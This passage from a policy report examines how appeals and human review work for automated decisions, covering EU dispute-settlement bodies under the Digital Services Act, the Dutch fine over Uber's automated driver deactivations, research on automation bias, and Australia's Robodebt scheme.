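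Maynard describes the reversal rate as the nearest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that the number of reversals sets a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, although the reversal rate is not itself an error rate. If a platform reverses a removal after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules, it has admitted a mistake. Wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only add to the true number, so the minimum still holds when the appeals are a biased sample, though it will be too low.

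Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, give an invented example in which a platform removes a million posts and promises that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong. It then reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were made for some reason other than a wrongful removal, such as a reviewer's goodwill. The paper is theoretical, so it contains no figures for any actual platform.

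TikTok's figures show how hard it is for outsiders to apply the check. TikTok reports about 7.1 million reversals, equal to 2.8% of the decisions in its own report and 4.2% of those in the database. It also reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, which implies that about 2.4% of the items it flagged were not violations. The reversals alone seem to exceed that share, but some of them concern earlier decisions, posts that TikTok had left up, or cases in which the user supplied new information. The check requires matching reversals to the decisions they undo, which the public data don't allow. Even with matched records, if the reversals conflicted with a platform's measured precision, Agarwal and colleagues would examine that measurement first.

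### What the outside bodies decide

Users take very few disputes to outside bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 submitted in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Some of the reasons are probably the same as why few people appeal health insurance denials, but users also have to learn that the bodies exist. Article 17 requires platforms to tell them, but Appeals Centre Europe says the platforms it covers don't do this clearly enough.

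*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified dispute bodies in eight EU countries. The writers work for either User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, or Tremau, which sells moderation software to platforms, so both employers benefit if the system grows. The paper reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings in 2025.

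Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, may rule for the user by default, without seeing the post, if the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were defaults. It ruled against platforms 88% of the time including defaults, and 59% of the time when it could review the content.

It reviewed nearly 600 cases about removed posts and overturned 52% of the removals. The rate was 65% for posts removed under rules on restricted goods and 48% for nudity, the category that included the Czech photo. For suspended accounts, the rate was 35%, from fewer than 150 cases. These rates depend on who appeals and which content platforms supply. A platform might find it easier to send the posts it is confident about, or it might send whatever its systems can locate.

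User Rights has the same problem. In disputes over restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions on the grounds that information was missing, and nearly all of those went to the user. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases. Maynard finds that platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes, according to their own reports, and suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage or that platforms may judge themselves too generously. Default rulings may also explain much of this loss rate, since a platform can lose because it didn't send the post.

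Most of the defaults involve suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even when the user has given all the details the platform asked for. Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube gave a different reason in 2025, saying that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending posts.

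A default ruling is meant to stop platforms from defeating an appeal by staying silent. But it doesn't include a finding that the user was right or an argument that might persuade the platform. Appeals Centre Europe receives messages every week from frustrated people who have won by default.

### Feeling fairly treated and getting a mistake corrected

An appeals process can make people feel that a platform treated them fairly, and it can also correct mistakes, but it can do the first without the second. A reviewer who listens patiently to everyone and upholds every removal might make people feel fairly treated but would correct no mistakes.

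Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy alone won't persuade people that a company has the right to decide what they may say. He draws on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give them understandable reasons and a chance to be heard. He therefore wants regulators to guarantee a "credible second look", with an impartial reviewer and remedies that can correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

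In a large online experiment, published in 2020 as *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several ways of appealing social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

Participants' written appeals may reveal more than their ratings. Many disputed the decision itself, but people also objected to automated moderation, inconsistent enforcement and the purpose of moderating posts at all. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot act on these broader objections, but a platform that reads them might learn something about its rules.

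Yurrita and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2023 with *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people about an automated loan decision, varying the stakes and whether the process included an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest the outcome. The option to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved people's ratings of the information they received. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

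The two results are compatible. Participants in the second experiment may have regarded an appeal as part of a fair procedure, regardless of what it achieves. Borrowers may also expect more from a bank's appeals process than Facebook users expect from Facebook's. The finding on human oversight raises doubts about Article 20's reliance on staff supervision, but it concerns how people perceive oversight. Staff may still correct errors that software misses, even if their presence doesn't reassure users.

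Who reviews the decision also affects how people see it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each described as made by paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, which is encouraging for the European dispute bodies. But whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it, so even an independent reviewer will struggle to satisfy people who lose.

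None of these experiments tested whether one appeal design corrects more errors than another. To find out, a platform could let a random half of the users who appeal add an explanation and evidence, while the other half only click a button. Experts who didn't know which group a case came from could judge what the right outcome was. The platform could then measure how many mistakes each design corrected and, separately, how fairly users felt they were treated.

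In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users a way to challenge moderation decisions that complied with the Digital Services Act (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). The Commission was concerned that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain their side or attach evidence. If they could, they might point out the blurring in a photo or explain that an apparent insult was a quotation.

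User Rights has some evidence that explanations help. At the start of a case, it sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites the platform to reconsider. In 2025, platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another, so a good explanation evidently achieves little unless someone at the platform is willing to read it. Some platforms may also concede to avoid the work of a full dispute.

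### Do rulings matter if platforms can ignore them?

The most obvious weakness of the outside bodies is that their rulings are not binding. User Rights measures the effect by how often the platform ends up treating the post as the body thinks it should, which includes cases where the body agreed with the platform all along. It also measures how often the person who complained gets what she wanted.

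| Platform | Outcome matches the body's view | User gets what she wanted |
|---|---:|---:|
| All platforms | 64.9% | – |
| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | – | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | about 13% | below 7% |

Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate a comparable rate because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did in response to its decisions. Three civil society groups brought it disputes about posts that platforms had left up, mostly over hate speech. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

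Defenders of the system reply that platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith and report the share of rulings they implement, so regulators can see which platforms ignore the rulings. Article 35 also lists implementing the rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. Eder and colleagues add that a well-reasoned ruling can help a user decide whether to go to court.

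These replies are reasonable for TikTok, which mostly complies, but much weaker for Meta unless a regulator is prepared to penalize it. About two-thirds of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions on removed posts were default rulings, which contain no reasoning about the post that a user could take to a judge. Requiring platforms to hand over the content would help these users more than making the rulings binding. A binding order to restore a post that nobody outside the platform has seen could put a genuine threat back online.

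### Can a body paid per case be impartial?

The dispute bodies get most of their money from fees that platforms pay for each case. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe planned to fund itself this way after its first year. Users choose the body, so one that often rules for users might attract more cases and earn more. A body could also become too friendly with the companies that pay it. Appeals Centre Europe has an additional link to Meta. According to Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, its founding grant came from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a review panel that Meta created and funded.

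The DSA bars out-of-court dispute settlement bodies from charging fees above their costs and from tying the pay of the people who decide cases to who wins. National regulators certify the bodies for up to five years and must check that they are independent of both platforms and users. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked for clearer guidance on reasonable fees and for common standards of expertise.

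Capping fees at cost removes the profit from an extra case, but a body still needs a steady supply of cases to keep its staff. Appeals Centre Europe's record makes crude favouritism unlikely. It upheld nearly half of the removals it reviewed and rejected all 19 complaints that platforms had left up posts selling restricted goods. Subtler bias is harder to rule out, but regulators could test for it by sending a random sample of decided cases to a second body, without the first ruling, and comparing the results.

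### Mass appeals

Platforms also worry about the number of appeals. Filing one takes the user almost no effort, while someone at the platform has to find the post and answer. Freshfields, a law firm that advises on these disputes, says platforms struggle to employ enough people to process cases in good faith. A coordinated group could file thousands of complaints to exhaust the reviewers, or to wear them down until they remove posts the group dislikes.

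Article 23 lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, after warning them. Platforms can also refuse to take part in an outside dispute if a body has already settled one about the same post on the same grounds. The outside bodies also reject some cases. In 2025, User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received as inadmissible. About half of the rejected cases fell outside Article 21.

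Complaints filed in large numbers are not necessarily abusive. Three civil society groups submitted disputes in bulk, and Appeals Centre Europe agreed with them in 68% of the cases it reviewed, though platforms mostly ignored those rulings. In March 2026 another group, Vigilia Tech, filed hundreds of disputes over racist comments on Instagram about a Champions League match. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. A platform that receives hundreds of valid complaints about the same kind of post could reduce its workload by fixing whatever let the posts through.

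Platforms can suspend people for making unfounded complaints, which risks shutting out some people whose complaints are valid. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. YouTube also reversed fewer than 10% of contested decisions, the lowest rate among the large platforms that disclosed one. Its original decisions may be better, or it may attract more hopeless complaints. But if its reviewers are too quick to reject appeals, they will also label some valid complaints unfounded and suspend the people who made them. An outside check on a random sample of the rejected complaints would help settle which explanation is right.

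## Uber's deactivated drivers and the demand for human review

Uber calls blocking a driver's account "deactivation". In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers in Europe without anyone reviewing the decisions first. Uber has appealed. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about six years before the fine.

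### How software blocked the accounts

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two examples of what the software treated as fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both can have innocent explanations. For example, a passenger may ask for the longer route, which location data alone might not show.

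The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software suspended drivers temporarily over suspected fraud or low ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The regulator found that these decisions broke Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally bans fully automated decisions with serious effects, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. In *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, a spokesman told Newman (2026) that drivers could not properly understand or challenge the decisions without adequate reasons.

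Uber disputes part of this account. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it says that the regulator examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate, saying that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

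That figure covers one reason for deactivation in one year and leaves out every driver the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The regulator has not published a total either (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many drivers lost income or how many of the suspicions were wrong.

The fine depends on the company's size as well as the harm. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Rijo calculates that this one is about 1.85% of Uber's turnover for 2025. As of 8 October 2026, no court had given a final decision on Uber's appeal.

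### What 171 drivers set in motion

The French drivers first wanted their data, which they needed to argue in labour courts that they were Uber's employees. LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) lists records of when they were connected, where they drove, and what customers and the platform had written about them. Uber had made this data hard to obtain and interpret.

LDH is the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. The GDPR lets people authorize a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, so the drivers did not each have to prepare a legal case. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from digital platforms, also assisted the drivers. Its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), says its research revealed the automated deactivations.

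The French regulator CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and additional material in 2021, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). It passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint led to three fines.

| Date of decision | Fine | What Uber had done |
|---|---:|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failed to inform drivers properly about their data |
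| July 2024 | €290 million | Sent drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Deactivated drivers automatically and told them too little about it |

Uber is contesting all three. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reported in August 2026 that the proceedings over the 2023 and 2024 fines were still under way.

### What individual drivers won in court

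Other drivers, mostly based in Britain, sued in Amsterdam while the regulators were working on the French complaint. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them, and some sued Ola, another ride-hailing company.

Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* why the deactivated Uber drivers lost in the first rulings, in March 2021. Uber said that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end a driver's contract. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven. The court therefore held that people had made the decisions, and that Uber did not have to explain its algorithm.

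Ola's drivers did better on the issue of automatic pay deductions, which Ola's system made when it classified a trip as invalid. The court ordered the company to disclose the main criteria behind these deductions and the role each had played, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct.

In April 2021 the court also ordered Uber to reinstate drivers dismissed by an algorithm (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But Uber had not defended that case, so the court did not test the company's claims about human review.

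The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did test them in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber presented in its defence. Software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to look beyond the software's output for other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud.

The judges wanted evidence that this had happened, but Uber could not show how the employees had influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers, or that anyone had contacted those three for their side of the story. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). It therefore treated the decisions as fully automated, and it rejected Uber's argument that trade secrecy justified withholding all information about them.

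The fourth driver lost because someone at Uber had interviewed him before the deactivation, which persuaded the court that a person had really been involved. But an interview does not prove that the interviewer could change the outcome or took the driver's answers seriously. If courts always accept an interview as enough, a company could briefly interview every driver and keep making deactivation decisions as before.

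The winning drivers had a right to an explanation, but Uber did not fully comply. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay that sum to two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### What the group complaint added

The lawsuits produced information and penalty payments for a few people, while the French complaint led a regulator to examine how Uber had treated drivers over four years and fine the company for it. The appeal judgment concerned permanent removals for fraud, in which Uber said a team had taken part. The fine concerned decisions in which the regulator found no human involvement: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and suspensions and removals for low ratings.

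A regulator can also find out what happened more easily than drivers can. The drivers who lost in 2021 could probably see only the messages they had received, so they could not easily contradict Uber's description of its own office. The Dutch authority could demand documents and question the company. Complaints from 171 people also make it harder to dismiss a problem as one driver's bad luck, although under the GDPR one well-supported complaint can be enough to start an investigation.

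The complaint did not compensate the drivers, because fines go to the state. They have to sue for their lost income, and Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action. A different collective action, described in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, challenges the algorithms that set drivers' pay and allocate trips. Its economic analysis, based on trip data that drivers requested from Uber, estimates that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the sample now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and come from a claimant, but they show that access to data can also help drivers in later disputes.

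It is also unclear whether the complaint changed Uber's system. The regulator says that the violations have stopped, and the period it examined ended in 2022, before it issued any of the three fines. The investigation may have prompted the change, but so may the lawsuits or an unrelated decision by Uber. A driver whom the software wrongly suspended in 2018 waited eight years for the regulator to rule that the practice was illegal.

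### What makes human review real

European data protection regulators say in their guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that symbolic involvement is not enough. The dispute over Uber's risk team shows how this requirement applies in practice.

The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software without being worse off for it. If confirming a deactivation takes one click but cancelling it needs a manager's approval, an employee with a long queue will confirm most of them. Uber's team in Krakow may have had this authority, but TaxiPoint quotes the appeal court's complaint that Uber had not made the employees' qualifications clear.

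A reviewer who sees only a fraud score can do little except agree with it. To judge a suspicious detour, she needs the route, the traffic, any messages between driver and passenger, and the driver's own explanation. In the United States, Uber now says that drivers can ask for another review in its app and submit audio or video recordings, which helps drivers who have them. Wilkins's *Uber Drivers Say They're Getting Locked Out of the App* describes Bernard Moses, whom Uber suspended in April 2024 over a customer complaint after more than 20,000 trips and an average rating of 4.99 out of 5. A reviewer should see that record, even though it doesn't prove that the complaint was false.

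An employee who had to check 200 flagged accounts in a seven-hour shift would have about two minutes for each, including the time to open the file. That might be enough to notice that a driver has the same name as a known fraudster, but not to phone the driver.

The reviewer should record what she looked at and why she agreed or disagreed with the software. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether she reviewed the case carefully or just clicked to approve the decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that the appeal court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a suspended driver and then decided what to do. Uber's protocols described a proper investigation but did not show that one had taken place.

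Records can also become a formality, so an operator needs to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. How often they overrule the software is a poor measure. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, 100 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each check the full list. One clears 50 drivers at random, which on average would clear 5 innocent drivers and 45 guilty ones. The other clears 50 innocent drivers. Both overrule the software 5% of the time, but the second corrects ten times as many of its errors.

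A better test is to add cases with a known answer to the reviewers' queue. If a company added 20 false accusations and its team confirmed 18 of them, it would have good reason to doubt the team's other decisions. The test cases would have to look realistic enough that the reviewers could not pick them out.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Even well-placed reviewers may defer to software. Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require. People follow bad advice from algorithms, sometimes reject good advice, and are poor at telling good advice from bad.

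Green thinks such policies can therefore do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let the agency that bought it blame the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that evidence.

Later experiments mostly support his view of how people behave. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at similar rates. When the system favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases.

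Experts have this problem too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with help from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI and been trained to question its advice, which they were free to reject. The half who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice.

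The work needed to make a correction also affects whether reviewers reject wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this group was more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Requiring reviewers to give a written reason only when they disagree with a system therefore encourages them to agree. An operator could avoid this by requiring a reason either way.

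Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effects of time pressure and incentives in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance, but a faulty assistant still made it worse.

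None of these experiments involved drivers' accounts, and the software in them was wrong far more often than a company would normally tolerate. Participants also had little information that the software lacked. This may be crucial, because the best evidence that human review can work comes from a case in which reviewers did have such information.

Allegheny County's system for screening reports of child mistreatment once miscalculated some of its risk scores because of a technical fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the person making the report and could look at the family's records, so they had independent reasons to doubt a strange score.

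That suggests a reviewer who hears from the driver is more useful than one who only rereads the software's output. But hearing from drivers costs more, so companies are likely to resist it. Green's demand for evidence still applies, because one good result from trained child-protection workers does not show that a team in Krakow would do as well.

### What the law now requires

Four laws set quite different requirements for the role of people in automated decisions: the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive (both adopted in 2024), and a Colorado law adopted in 2026.

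| Law | Decisions it covers | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A ban with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws; human review on request where a company relies on contract or consent | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones for managing workers | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 on paper, but the high-risk rules it relies on start in December 2027 |
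| Colorado's law | Important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, that automated technology materially influences | Notice, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | January 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through digital platforms | A human decision before any suspension or termination, written reasons, and review on request | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |

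Article 22's main weakness is that it covers only fully automated decisions. The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to an explanation in the same way, which Metikoš criticizes because an algorithm can be decisive even when a person signs off on the result. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A platform whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score might therefore fall under Article 22, although the SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company supplies to another.

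In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, and the proposal is still pending. Under the proposed wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Uber could then argue more easily that it needs automatic suspensions to run its service. Drivers would keep the right to ask for human review afterwards, and the quality of that review would matter more.

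Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision, so it would help some people whom Article 22 leaves out. But it gives them only a right to an explanation, not a right to have anyone reconsider the decision. Its start date is also not entirely clear. The Act set 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for this kind of high-risk system until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter they postponed, but it relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so a company could plausibly refuse to apply it until then.

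Colorado passed a broader law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law covers decisions in which software plays a substantial part, so a company can't avoid it just by having an employee click "confirm". But companies must offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable. A company that makes very large numbers of small decisions could argue that reviewing them costs too much, even if each one matters a great deal to the person it affects. How broadly this exception applies may depend on the state attorney general's rules, which were still in draft in late 2026.

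The Platform Work Directive is the strictest of the four and fits Uber's drivers best. It protects self-employed people as well as employees, so drivers don't have to prove their employment status first. The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee its systems must have the training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

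It also requires platforms to correct a decision that has violated someone's rights, or pay compensation, and then to take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. The French drivers had no such rule when they complained. The rule's effect will depend on how each country writes it into national law, a process that IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described as unfinished in August 2026.

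The strongest objection to requiring a human decision before every suspension is that it takes time. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, Uber should block the driver's account within minutes. The Directive does not forbid this, but Uber would need someone on duty to make the decision. A suspected detour worth a few euros is not as urgent, and Uber could ask the driver what happened before suspending him.

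## Robodebt in Australia: successful appeals that left the system unchanged

The Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A tribunal overturned many of the debts, and in March 2017 one of its members explained why the method behind them was unlawful. The government kept using the method for another 32 months. It eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

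These figures come from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. It reported in July 2023, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released an official summary. The Commission called Robodebt a massive systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt's software compared these totals with the earnings people had declared to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software split the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

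Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 over 13 fortnights of the year. In the other 13, she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, she can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces her benefit by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
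| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $175 | $175 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $425 |

The software would conclude that she owes $5,525, and a 10% penalty would bring the demand to about $6,080. She actually owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but most recipients had irregular incomes. Before Robodebt, staff used it only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. When the department tested averaging in 2014, just over 95% of the resulting debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Some differences may have been small, but the test was a clear warning that averaging could not replace a proper calculation.

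The software applied a fixed rule and used no machine learning. A lawyer who knew the rule could check its results with a calculator, so nobody needed the kinds of explanation researchers have developed for complex models. Recipients were in a worse position, because the department gave them a total and a period of employment that might be wrong.

### Finding payslips from five years ago

Before Robodebt, staff examined a person's file and could use legal powers to get records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the tax office's figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department had never warned them to keep their payslips that long.

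People who did not reply to the department could end up with a debt. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not reply to its attempts to contact them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. Similar barriers stop patients from appealing insurance denials.

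After the department issued a debt notice, people still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before it automatically deducted money from their payments. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds, and it paid private debt collectors a commission on what they recovered.

By early 2017, people were publicly arguing about how often the system was wrong. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. But that 20% covered only people whom the department had questioned and then cleared. It left out everyone with a false debt, including people like the seasonal worker who never found their payslips, so the true error rate was probably much higher.

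### A ruling that corrected one debt

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that someone owed money. He set aside the debt and directed the department to recalculate it from fortnightly salary records, which the department had the legal power to obtain. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled against Robodebt four more times that year.

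One of the department's lawyers reviewed the March decision and found no legal error in it, so the department did not appeal, but it continued to average other people's incomes.

By not appealing, the department also kept the ruling out of public view. The tribunal heard welfare cases in two stages. The first was held in private, and its decisions were not published. An appeal to the second stage would have made Carney's reasoning public. In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, dropped an appeal against another ruling on averaging. A lawyer had pointed out that this appeal would expose the question of legality and undermine the scheme's "whole approach".

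Tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunal members as a higher court's judgment binds lower courts. But if the tribunal had published Carney's ruling, recipients could have quoted it and other members could have followed it. The Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts calculated by averaging, and 114 in which it did. In those 114 cases, the members, unlike Carney, did not consider the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. The department had not told tribunal members about the rulings against it, or that it had chosen not to appeal them.

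Some tribunal members had accepted averaging and others had rejected it. The department could have settled the question by appealing, but it used the disagreement as a reason to carry on, after withholding information that might have resolved it. In the department's defence, a large agency can't rewrite its policy whenever one tribunal member disagrees with it.

Even if the department had fully followed every ruling for the person concerned, few people would have benefited. There were 431 cases, and the government eventually repaid about 880 times that many people. It had to stop averaging to help the rest.

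### Why the rulings did not change the rule

Some people received notice of a Robodebt decision, recognized the error, appealed and won, which corrected their own cases. The last step, changing the system, failed because nobody with authority over the scheme turned the rulings into a new rule.

The system may have stayed unchanged because the rulings never reached the right people. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the March decision. She told the Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, though they had other work too.

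But staff had already picked out the important decisions, so the department did not need to read all 13,000. By 18 May 2017 its chief lawyer had a summary that included Carney's ruling and said there were no grounds for appeal. She later accepted that she had failed to ensure that anyone monitored the legal issues these decisions raised.

Much of the other evidence suggests that senior officials did not want to know whether averaging was lawful. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that it might not be. In 2017, officials there withheld this advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints, and then misled his office about how the department had responded to it. In August 2018, a law firm also concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permitted, but the department did not have the advice finalized or act on it.

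One reason for this reluctance was that the government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, which it could not achieve without averaging. Robodebt saved an estimated $406 million but cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that both departments identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention. That would help when officials haven't heard of a ruling, but less when they are trying to avoid one. The report also recommends publishing significant first-stage decisions, which seems more promising because recipients, lawyers and journalists could then use a ruling that the department would rather ignore.

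The department changed the system in early 2017 after heavy public criticism. It added a manual step before averaging, which reduced the automation but kept the unlawful rule. Averaging $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives the same false result whether an employee or the software does it.

The department also had a good opportunity to stop. From February to August 2017 it suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not completed their review. Carney's ruling came during this partial pause, but the department later resumed averaging for them. According to the Australian Government's response to the Commission, there were 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later versions of the programme. About four in five reviews therefore came under versions that began in 2017 or later, although many of those reviews did not lead to an averaged debt.

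### How court action ended the scheme

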